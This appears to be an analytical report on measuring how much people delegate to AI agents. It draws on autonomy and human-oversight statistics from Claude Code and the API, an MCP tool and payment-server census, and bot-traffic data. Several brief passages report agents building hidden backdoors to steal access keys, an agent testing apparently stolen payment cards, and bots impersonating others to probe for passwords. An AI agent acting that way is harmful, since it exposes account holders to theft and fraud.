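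Anthropic included only sessions with a person in the conversation. It left out non-interactive sessions, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions in non-interactive sessions, so the 70% and 20% figures are likely too high for Claude Code as a whole.

Autonomy also varies by product. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code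 session contained a single human prompt.

More capable models don't fully explain this. When the researchers compared only conversations that ran on Claude Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. So autonomy can rise because people move to a different interface, even if the model stays the same. However, the people who choose Claude Code may also already be more willing to delegate.

### Tool calls from other companies' agents

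The API sample is broader than Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls in the sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard, so the 80% includes agents that no person supervises.

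The 73% of calls labeled as having human involvement is best treated as an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but the "human involved" labels were sometimes wrong. A transcript can contain a person's words although nobody is steering the agent, for example when it screens a customer's message for abuse. These mistakes inflate the figure, so judging by the records, at least about 27% of the calls had no person involved.

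However, a firm may have staff review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The ceiling therefore applies only to human involvement visible at the time of the call, and the share of actions that someone eventually reviews could be higher.

Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. It appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex work may also come disproportionately from experienced users, though Anthropic can't measure users' experience on the API.

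Sampling by tool call gives long jobs more weight. If one coding job makes 180 tool calls and ten restaurant bookings make two each, software accounts for 90% of the calls but only one of the eleven jobs. The finding that software engineering made up nearly 50% of API tool calls therefore describes the volume of agents' activity and may overstate software's share of the jobs people hand over.

The same effect also affects the 0.8% figure. If each restaurant booking in the example ends with a nonrefundable payment, 5% of the calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven jobs include an irreversible action. A file-editing agent can make hundreds of harmless calls, which lower the average without making the payments any safer. Even in Anthropic's sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions.

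Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and the most alarming one, in which agents built hidden backdoors for stealing access keys, may well have been security tests. Anthropic can't tell tests from real use, and it doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through. It also leaves out groups with too few customers to protect their privacy, so a rare use with very high stakes would not appear.

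### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that is right, delegation could grow quickly without any new model if people loosened their settings or a company changed a default. Today's logs would then understate how much people could delegate to agents within months.

One argument for the overhang is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. If capability were the only limit, they should have jumped each time a better model came out. But people don't all switch models on the same day, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so some smoothness would appear anyway. Jellyfish Research separated the models and found that the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 minutes, within the range of the older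 Opus 4.6. That pattern fits Anthropic's argument better than Jellyfish's conclusion that new models make agents run longer.

Anthropic also points to its own staff, who interrupted or corrected Claude Code less often between August and December 2025 while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This shows that performance and independence rose together, but not that there is a gap between them.

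METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran, so the gap between them doesn't show that people use only a small fraction of what the model can do. An agent that finished a five-hour task in 20 minutes would reach METR's level but appear in Anthropic's data as a 20-minute turn. Anthropic says in a note that it doesn't try to reason across the two metrics, although it suggests in the main text that together they show practice lagging behind ability.

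The 50% success rate also matters, because someone who wants a working program has good reason to stay and supervise an agent that fails half the time. It would be odd to call that supervision unused capacity.

A fairer comparison would measure people's actual requests by how long the work would take a human. OpenAI's researchers have attempted this for Codex, the company's rival to Claude Code. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model read requests from a small random sample of individual users and estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Among users active in a given month, the share who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

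| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | Human working time of tasks the model completes half the time | Nearly 5 hours |
| Longest Claude Code turns (99.9th percentile) | Time the agent ran before stopping | About 42 minutes |
| Codex users' largest requests, May 2026 | Estimated human working time of the task | 8 hours or more for 25.6% of users |

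On this evidence, many people already ask agents for work at least as large as METR's five-hour tasks. But the figures count anyone who made even one such request in a month, and the estimates describe what people asked for, whether or not the agent delivered it. The sample also included only users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, who may not be typical.

A user could ask an agent for a day's work and still correct it every few minutes, so a large request doesn't mean that the user left the agent to work alone. The opening message of a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that people hand over a broad task first and then refine it.

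Some overhang probably exists, since people delegate different amounts to the same model when it is in a different product, but its size is unknown. To measure it, a company could randomly select some users, let their agents run longer between check-ins on comparable jobs, and see whether the work got worse. If it did, the extra supervision had been improving the work.

### Beyond Anthropic and beyond software

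In the Codex data, agents' share of use also depends heavily on whether one counts people or output. Over 28 days in mid-2026, fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. A report could therefore accurately describe agents as a niche product or as the main way companies use OpenAI's models, depending on the group and measure it chose.

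Agents and chatbots are hard to separate by product. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, and so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. A measure of agent work that counted all of Codex and none of ChatGPT would include many plain conversations and miss a lot of tool use. About two-thirds of both individual and business users never ran two Codex tasks at once that week, whereas OpenAI's own staff usually did.

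Delegation in ordinary chats has not risen steadily. Anthropic's Economic Index calls a conversation "directive" when the user hands over a complete task, and its September 2025 edition reported that the directive share had jumped from 27% to 39%. The trend had partly reversed by the January 2026 edition, which found that conversations in which people learn, get feedback or work through a task with Claude had grown to just over half of those on Claude.ai. Automated use still dominated on the API, where software sends most of the requests. Extrapolating from the jump to 39% would have given the wrong direction for the next edition.

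A directive conversation is also weaker evidence of delegation than it sounds. "Translate this document" is directive, but the translation changes nothing until the user does something with it.

Programming dominates several other sources, but not all. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, which found that 58% of tokens went to programming. Long jobs use more tokens, so counting tokens gives them more weight, as counting tool calls does. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has a different mix of users, and their most common tasks were productivity and learning. Johnston and colleagues add that people also used it for shopping, media, careers and travel. Most of the detailed evidence on approvals and interruptions comes from programmers, who can run code to see whether it works, whereas a traveller may not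 discover that an agent has booked the wrong flight until they reach the airport.

Surveys of the people who build agents suggest tighter control than the Claude Code logs do. *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 306 practitioners and, in Stein's summary, found that current deployments focus on tasks with few steps. Anthropic cites the same work as evidence that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by humans. A single Claude Code prompt, by contrast, sets off around ten actions on average. Both findings can be true, because a programmer who lets an agent run through 100 steps can inspect the result before anyone else sees it, while a company whose agent deals with customers may have only one chance to get the answer right.

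## Which tools agents are being given

Usage logs belong to the companies that sell the models, and each company sees only its own customers. Outsiders can study tools more easily because developers publish many of them with a description of what they do. A catalogue of tools shows what people could equip an agent to do, but not how closely they supervise it.

The dominant standard for such tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar writes a small program called an MCP server. The server offers one or more tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. One tool might list appointments and another might add them. Once a user connects the server to an agent, the agent's language model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the server carries out the request. The same server works with agents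 from different companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support the standard.

Public servers can appear months before the same ability reaches ordinary users. In Stein's example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Most servers probably aren't followed by a similar tool in a major app. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

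### How the study sorted 177,436 tools

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute, published in March 2026, started with 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub, the Smithery registry and two popular lists. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools each.

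The model extracted the list of tools from each server's README, the file in which developers describe their software. The dataset therefore lists what developers advertised, which may differ from what the tools do. It also has only one snapshot of each server, from October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for newer ones. If a server launched in January 2025 and added a payment tool in September, the dataset dates that tool to January.

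Such changes are probably common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 72,606 versions of 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, an average of more than three per server. None of those records includes the servers' tools, so a regulator who watched only the registry couldn't tell when a harmless server gained a risky tool.

Stein had the model sort every tool into one of three types:

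- Perception tools read or fetch data, such as a search for tickets on Ticketmaster.
- Reasoning tools plan or analyse, such as a calculator.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

The action category is broad. It includes tools that log in to websites, make phone calls and move robotic arms. A tool that runs Python code also counts, even if the agent only uses it to add up a column of numbers.

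The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow server connects to something specific, such as one company's payment service, while a general one lets the agent use the open web or a whole computer.

Stein matched tools to jobs using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It contains 18,796 task descriptions, too many for the model to process at once, so the model first selected one of 12 broad fields, then a cluster of tasks within it, then a single task. The finer matches were less reliable, and the study mostly reports results by broad field.

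The measure of stakes also comes from O\*NET, which surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Each tool gets the rating of the occupation it supports, which can overstate or understate the stakes. The medical tools in the dataset can process images but can't authorise prescriptions, yet they get the rating of a medical job. A tool that can delete a live database would probably get the middling rating of a systems administrator.

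People with graduate degrees in machine learning checked the labels by classifying samples of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. The table gives their raw agreement with the model and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
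| Broad field of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow-purpose or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Type of payment ability | 83% | 0.42 |

The 78% agreement on field of work is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the tools are for software. A rater who answered "software" every time would agree with the model about that often. The action label is the most reliable of the four.

### What people download

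Stein estimated use from downloads on NPM and PyPI, which programmers use to install software. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Action tools made up 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that could act.

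Among published tools, by contrast, 36% are action tools and 51% only read data. General-purpose servers stayed at about a fifth of all published servers. Developers are still writing many tools that look things up, but programmers increasingly install the ones that control a browser or a computer.

NPM and PyPI record which server someone installs, not which of its tools an agent then calls. The study therefore counts one install as one use of every tool on the server:

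action share = Σ (d × a) / Σ (d × n)

Here d is a server's downloads in a month, a is its number of action tools and n is its total number of tools.

Suppose there are only two servers, a calendar reader with two reading tools and a browser server with 20 tools, 15 of them action tools. In a month with 100 calendar installs and five browser installs, action tools account for 75 of 300 tool downloads, or 25%. If browser installs then rise to 50, the share becomes 750 of 1,200, or 62.5%, although two-thirds of the installs are for the calendar reader. A person who installs the browser server only to read the news still adds 15 action-tool downloads.

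Since the study keeps each server's list of tools fixed, the rise from 27% to 65% must come from people installing a different mix of servers. A few popular servers could account for most of the rise, because 13 servers received 79.3% of NPM downloads. Stein acknowledges that mislabelling a few heavily used servers could affect the results.

O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* offers some independent evidence of the shift towards browsers. It ranked servers by GitHub stars and found that browser control stood out, with 61,000 stars for Browser Use and 18,425 for Playwright MCP. Like installs, though, stars measure interest, and starring a project takes even less effort than installing it.

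Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth, have any download data. The counts also depend on how people install software. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine for every job may install the same server each time, while a company that keeps its own copy may add only one download for hundreds of staff. The counts leave out the ready-made connectors in the Claude app, as well as servers that run on someone else's computer, which an agent can use without installing anything. In the August 2026 registry, about 27% of version records listed no package to download.

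Stein warns that the download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, rather than what companies use routinely. The figures do lean towards programmers, with software and IT accounting for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. On Smithery, whose own counts include remote servers, the software share of use was lower, at 80% or less.

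Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations. Stein identifies finance as an exception, because high-stakes financial jobs have more action tools than the overall trend predicts. But that trend explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so almost any job could be well above or below it. The number of finance tools is better evidence than how far that number exceeds the trend.

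A more serious problem for this kind of monitoring is that a general-purpose tool's description doesn't show what an agent uses it for. A tool that clicks a mouse has the same description whether it is opening a weather forecast or confirming a bank transfer, while a tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious function. As people switch to general tools, the registry reveals less about what agents do. Stein suggests tracking skill files instead, the written instructions that Lee and colleagues counted, because someone who wants a browser agent to file tax returns will probably write down how to do it.

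### Servers that handle payments

The study counted 47 payment servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. To find them, the model scored each server from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: can only show information, such as invoices or past payments
- 2: can create a payment request or link
- 3: can pay through an outside company such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: can pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency

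It isn't clear which level of this scale the count starts at. The paper's text describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments, but its chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments". If the total includes level 1, some of these servers let an agent see a bank balance but not spend from it.

The count also leaves out tools that can make payments but weren't designed to. The model's instructions use Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, as an example of a server that scores 0. An agent with control of a computer and a card number could still type the number into a checkout page. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026) lists several newer standards for agent payments, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol. A search limited to MCP servers would miss tools that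 use only those standards.

Payment servers multiplied about 34-fold in 13 months, close to the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds. If the average number of tools per server stayed about the same, payment servers remained a roughly constant share of all servers. The timing of their growth is a little uncertain. In a web summary of the study, Stein gives 46 payment servers for January 2025 and over 1,200 for January 2026, which would mean that up to a quarter of the February total appeared within a month, unless the classification changed.

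These counts don't measure how much money agents move. A server that has never sent a payment counts the same as one that moves millions, and telling them apart requires payment records. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, with people still making the transactions. That is compatible with 1,578 payment servers if most of them are experiments.

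The tool monitor is part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Stein recommends it for early scanning, so that if a new kind of payment tool spreads, a regulator could interview firms or ask AI companies for usage data. The study also proposes indicators for later work, such as agents' share of all transactions.

According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to examine the risks of agents in payments and financial markets. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank works closely with the institute on risks from AI agents. Neither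 her letter nor her speech mentions the tool monitor, so it is hard to tell how much the Bank relies on it.

### Larger counts and private tools

The institute's public dashboard ends in February 2026. Later counts can't extend its trend because they cover different collections. The definition of a server also varies. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found more than 20,000 servers in one directory, and accepted a listing as valid only if its code depended on an MCP software kit.

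*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, has the largest count, with 696,291 tools collected from 123,069 servers in May 2026. That is nearly four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but much of the difference is probably because Cohere searched seven directories.

| Source | Date of data | Servers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | 2025 | 8,401 | Valid projects from six marketplaces |
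| Stein | February 2026 | 19,388 | GitHub and Smithery, after filtering |
| Cohere | May 2026 | 123,069 | Seven public directories, without duplicates |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | August 2026 | 21,643 | The public MCP registry |

Cohere also used a much stricter test. Stein's model assigned each tool to the field of work that fitted it best, whereas Cohere's counted a tool only if it could complete a task listed in O\*NET from start to finish. This excluded tools that only inform a person or handle one step. About 18,000 tools passed, or 2.6%. Over a thousand of those match a single graphic design task, generating new images, while 419 of 923 occupations have no tools.

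However, a low pass rate is weak evidence that exposure is low. A tool that sends payments could let an agent empty an account even if the tool fails Cohere's test because paying is only one step in a bookkeeper's task.

All these counts miss private tools. Companies write unpublished MCP servers for their own databases and internal systems, and Cohere thinks many of these handle back-office work. If so, some of the agents with the most valuable access use tools that no public registry lists. Surveys and interviews could cover these tools, but Stein estimates that those methods lag by months or a year.

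Public tools may also become less representative as agents get better at programming. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the servers that developers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. For now this adds to the public supply, because people publish what their coding agents write. But an agent that can write a tool during a job, use it once and delete it doesn't need a registry. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start working that way.

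## Automated and AI-agent traffic as a share of web activity

Any agent that looks something up or shops online has to request pages from websites, whether or not its tools appear in a public registry. Companies that deliver and protect websites handle requests for pages, images and other files, and several publish estimates of how many of those requests come from software.

Estimates of bot traffic can greatly overstate delegation to AI agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network serves millions of websites, found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. That figure counts every program that visits websites, including many crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Agents doing a task for somebody make up a far smaller share of requests.

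### How firms tell people, bots and agents apart

The simplest signal of automated traffic is the user-agent string, a line of text that is normally included in a web request and names the browser or program making it. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for its training crawler and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

Any bot can send requests under another bot's name. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, found that a significant portion of requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' systems. Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, describes a likely case in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). On one day in August, the largest AI crawler in his traffic used the name of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and made about half of some 3,000 requests. Most of the requested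 paths he exported were places where developers leave passwords and access keys. Cloudflare's dashboard still counted these requests in his AI crawler total.

A firm can check the name a crawler gives against its network address. Common Crawl, for example, publishes the addresses its crawler uses. This check exposes impostors, but it doesn't help with a crawler that hides its identity. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of running a crawler that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and rotated through unlisted addresses. According to Cloudflare, this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bot.

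An IP address also shows where an agent runs, which may differ from where its user is. Meta's Muse, a personal agent, works from a browser on a rented cloud computer. In a sample of its traffic, 99.3% of requests came from data-centre networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). An agent running on its user's laptop shares the user's home IP address.

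Firms also look at behaviour, such as how a visitor uses the keyboard and screen, but this can mistake people for bots and bots for people. Cloudflare points out that some people browse with screen readers or automate a ticket purchase for when sales open at night, and that some companies route all their employees' traffic through one service. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged real traffic often enough to produce "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%.

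Cryptographic signatures are the strongest check. Under a standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and the website verifies the signature, which an impostor can't forge without the key. But signing is voluntary, and the signature identifies the operator but doesn't show what the user asked the agent to do.

All these checks work less reliably when an agent drives its user's ordinary browser. The request then carries Chrome's name and comes from a home IP address, and the user may already be logged in. The user might also take over halfway through, making the visit partly human. Help Net Security notes that controls based on bot names don't cover such agents. Firms probably record many of them as people, which makes the published agent counts too low by an unknown amount. The uncounted agents may also have the most access, since a browser logged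 in to someone's bank lets an agent do more than a blank browser in a data centre.

### What each series counts

The best-known figures come from three firms with different customers and different units.

| Series | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva, owned by Thales | 51% automated in 2024, 53% in 2025 | Traffic the firm observes on the sites and applications it defends |
| Cloudflare, web pages | 57.5% from bots in June 2026 | Requests for HTML, the main text file of a page |
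| Cloudflare, everything | 35.5% from bots in July to September 2026 | Requests for files of every type |
| HUMAN Security | AI-driven traffic up 187% from January to December 2025 | Growth among the firm's customers, not a share |

Imperva sees a lot of the traffic that attackers send to login pages and checkouts. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that bad bots made up 40% of the traffic Imperva observed in 2025, or about three-quarters of its automated traffic. PPC Land puts the malicious share of bot traffic in public reporting at roughly a third. Imperva's 53% figure for automated traffic is therefore probably too high for the web as a whole. It leaves only 13% for all other automation, including search crawlers and AI agents.

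Cloudflare's two figures come from the same network. A person's browser loads a page and then the images, scripts and other files that go with it, while a crawler that wants only text can skip most of them. Suppose bots request nothing but pages, and people's browsers request 1.5 more files for each page. Out of 100 page requests, bots make 57.5 and people make 42.5. With the extra files, people make 106.25 requests, and the bots' share falls to 35.1%:

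57.5 / (57.5 + 42.5 × 2.5) = 35.1%

Real traffic is more complicated, but the example shows how bots can make most page requests and only about a third of all requests. Neither figure covers the whole internet. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* notes that the page measure leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, gaming and email.

People often confuse the two. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, compared Cloudflare's June figure with a 30% bot share of web traffic nine months earlier. The 30% almost certainly came from the all-requests series, which stood at 30.13% in the third quarter of 2025. That series had risen to only 33.21% by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

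A change in how Cloudflare classifies traffic can also look like a rise in the use of bots or agents. On September 24, 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped about two percentage points, and it stayed near 39.6% for the rest of the month. The jump came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated. In June, Anthropic's Claude-User went from below 3.11% to 10.78% of traffic from verified bots (ones whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed) in a single month. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare had probably just started to verify it.

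HUMAN's growth figure depends on the months it compares. AI-driven traffic peaked in October at 3.61 times its January level, then ended the year at 2.87 times. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) links the peak to AI companies collecting training data before four model releases in November and December. If that's right, part of the growth reflects the companies' release schedules rather than what people asked AI to do.

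All three firms sell tools for managing bots. Manic complains that Cloudflare measures the problem, frames it and sells the fix. This commercial interest is a reason to check which measure a firm puts in its headline, but it doesn't make the underlying counts wrong. The firms also have a reason to count accurately, because one that routinely mistook shoppers for bots would lose customers.

### The crossover that came early

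In March 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted that bot traffic would overtake human traffic at the end of 2027. On June 3 he said agentic traffic was "growing so fast that bots have now passed human traffic online", which he called a first in the internet's history.

This is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's own earlier data. Cloudflare (2025) reported that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven points more than people. On December 2, people made 47%, non-AI bots made 44%, and AI bots and Google's crawler made the rest. Unless Cloudflare has since changed its method, bots together were already making more page requests than people before Prince made his forecast. Their combined share rose by only about four points from December to June, from 53% to 57.4%. Thales dates the crossover to 2023.

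Bots still make up less than half of all requests in Cloudflare's count. Their share rose by 5.36 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace it would reach half in 2029, so Prince's original date could turn out to be too early. Depending on the series and the firm, his forecast came true early, was made after the event had already happened, or remains open. Such a forecast is worth scoring only if the forecaster names the series in advance.

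Prince's explanation is also doubtful. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* argues that agents are the smallest category in Cloudflare's own data and that most AI traffic is scraping for training. The post harshly criticizes his motives, since Cloudflare sells a way to charge crawlers, but later data support it on the size of the categories. From July to September 2026, training accounted for 47.62% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare tracks, and fetching pages in response to users accounted for 3.66%. Agents that pass as people don't support Prince's explanation either, because they would be counted as human traffic.

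Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, has since made a bolder forecast that bot traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years if current trends continue. To get there from June's page figures, the ratio of bots to people would have to almost quadruple every year. In HUMAN's data for 2025, automated traffic grew 23.51% and human traffic grew 3.10%, so the ratio rose by about 20%. Five years at that rate would bring it to a little over three to one. Seifert added that he had "called it wrong at every point along the way", though Cloudflare's previous error was to expect bots to overtake people later than they did.

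### Separating agents from crawlers

HUMAN divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers that fetch current information, such as prices, for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. Traffic from agents grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. After that growth it was still only about 2% of the total, and published accounts differ on what that total includes.

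In December 2025, agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's report, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers. Over the whole year agents averaged only about 0.6%, since crawlers and scrapers accounted for 99.4%. HUMAN's chief executive, Stu Solomon, told MediaPost that agents made up about 2% of the online traffic the company observed (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, 2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) treats his figure as a share of AI-driven traffic, and the December data support that reading.

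Solomon also said that about half of the traffic HUMAN sees is non-human. AI-driven traffic is only part of that half, so 1.7% of AI-driven traffic is at most about 0.85% of the total. The 2% figure therefore can't be a share of all traffic.

A better estimate needs the AI-driven share of all traffic. Cloudflare found that AI bots, leaving out Google's crawler, made an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Using that share, out of every million page requests:

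- AI bots make 42,000 (4.2% of a million).
- Agents make about 714 of those (1.7% of 42,000), or 0.07% of the million.
- A year earlier, before the 80-fold growth, agents would have made about nine.

If agent traffic grew 80-fold again while other traffic stayed the same, agents would make about 57,000 requests, or 5.4% of the new total. The estimate of agents' current share could easily be several times too high or too low, because it combines data from two firms with different customers, and HUMAN's growth rate may cover whole years while the 1.7% is for December. Even so, the share is much closer to one request in a thousand than to one in fifty.

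False alarms are a serious problem when agents' share of requests is this small. People make about 470,000 of the million requests. A detector that mistook 0.5% of these for agent requests would produce 2,350 false alarms, over three times the number of real agent requests.

The definition of an agent makes an even larger difference. ChatGPT-User, the bot that reads pages to answer a user's question, made up 31.8% of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's 2025 data. HUMAN can't be counting it as an agent, because the traffic it attributes to agents totals only 0.6%. But the bot does carry out a small task for a person, and including it would raise agents' share of AI-driven traffic from 0.6% to over 32%, and their share of all page requests from about 0.03% to 1.4%. HUMAN's narrower category is more useful for estimating exposure, because reading a page changes nothing outside the agent.

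The 50.6% often quoted for training crawlers has a similar problem with its denominator. PPC Land gives it as a share of total traffic in one week and puts search crawlers at 10.7%. Together they would make up 61.3% of traffic, but all bots combined made only 57.4% of page requests that week. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) gives a nearly identical figure for June, 52%, but as a share of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare identifies. If AI bots made 4.2% of page requests, their 2025 average, and training crawlers made 50.6% of those, training crawlers would account for about 2% of all page requests, though AI bots' share had probably grown by June.

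Newer data show fast but erratic growth. DataDome, another bot-management firm, recorded 12.5 million requests from agentic browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September. A third of September's total came from Muse, which became fully available only on September 22. Traffic from Comet, Perplexity's browser, fell by 65% between July and September. HUMAN had recorded a 4.3% monthly fall in agent traffic in May. Total agent traffic can evidently shift when one product launches or one browser loses popularity.

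DataDome's headline number is much larger. It counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" in the third quarter, but almost half came from two Meta bots that collect and index pages. If a third of the quarter's requests came in September, agentic browsers made about 0.7% of that month's requests.

### Why one task can make hundreds of requests

A person who wants a camera might look at one page of search results, two reviews and two shops, which makes five pages. An agent doing the same job has little reason to stop there, because another page costs it almost nothing and might improve the answer. It could run ten searches and open twelve results from each, then check the price of six cameras at twenty shops. That makes 250 page requests:

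10 + (10 × 12) + (6 × 20) = 250

PPC Land suggests that an agent may make thousands of requests for such a task, though it doesn't cite measurements.

Agents' share of web traffic can overstate how much people delegate to them, because an agent may make many more requests per task than a person does. If agents handle one camera search in every 100 and make 250 requests, while people make 495 requests for the other 99, agents account for 34% of requests but only 1% of searches. Their share of requests could also rise without anybody delegating more, for example if a new version of the agent checked forty shops instead of twenty.

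Web traffic can also understate how much people delegate to agents. An agent that orders through a shop's API or an MCP server may never request a web page. As more shops offer such connections, page requests per task could fall while people delegate more.

Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots make billions of unnecessary requests for pages that haven't changed since their last visit. If a site notified bots when its pages changed, its traffic would fall, but the bots would still get the same information.

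### What traffic can indicate about delegation

Traffic data come out monthly or even daily, so they can show within days that people have started to use a new agent, as they did with Muse. They also show which kinds of sites agents visit. In HUMAN's 2025 data, 46.6% of agent traffic went to retail sites and only 0.23% to financial services. HUMAN's customers aren't a representative sample of websites, but a steady rise in the financial share would be worth investigating.

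The type of page an agent visits gives a little evidence of its authority. HUMAN found that 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login and other authentication pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. An agent on an account page probably used a customer's login, which means that someone gave it access. The page type doesn't show whether the agent may only check a delivery date or may also change the address and place orders.

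Completed purchases have to be counted from payment records, because a visit to a checkout page doesn't show that an agent bought anything. HUMAN treats these visits as autonomous transactions without direct human involvement, but an agent can fill a basket and leave the user to place the order, or it can fail to pay. HUMAN's researchers watched one agent add payment cards 11 times and attempt payment six times across two sessions, apparently to find out which stolen cards still worked. Ordinary crawlers also visit such pages. PPC Land reports that Kinsta, a web hosting company, recorded one crawler requesting shopping-cart pages 3.75 million times in a day.

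Forms are just as ambiguous, because signing up for a newsletter and applying for a loan would both count. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached sensitive pages, and about four-fifths of those were forms.

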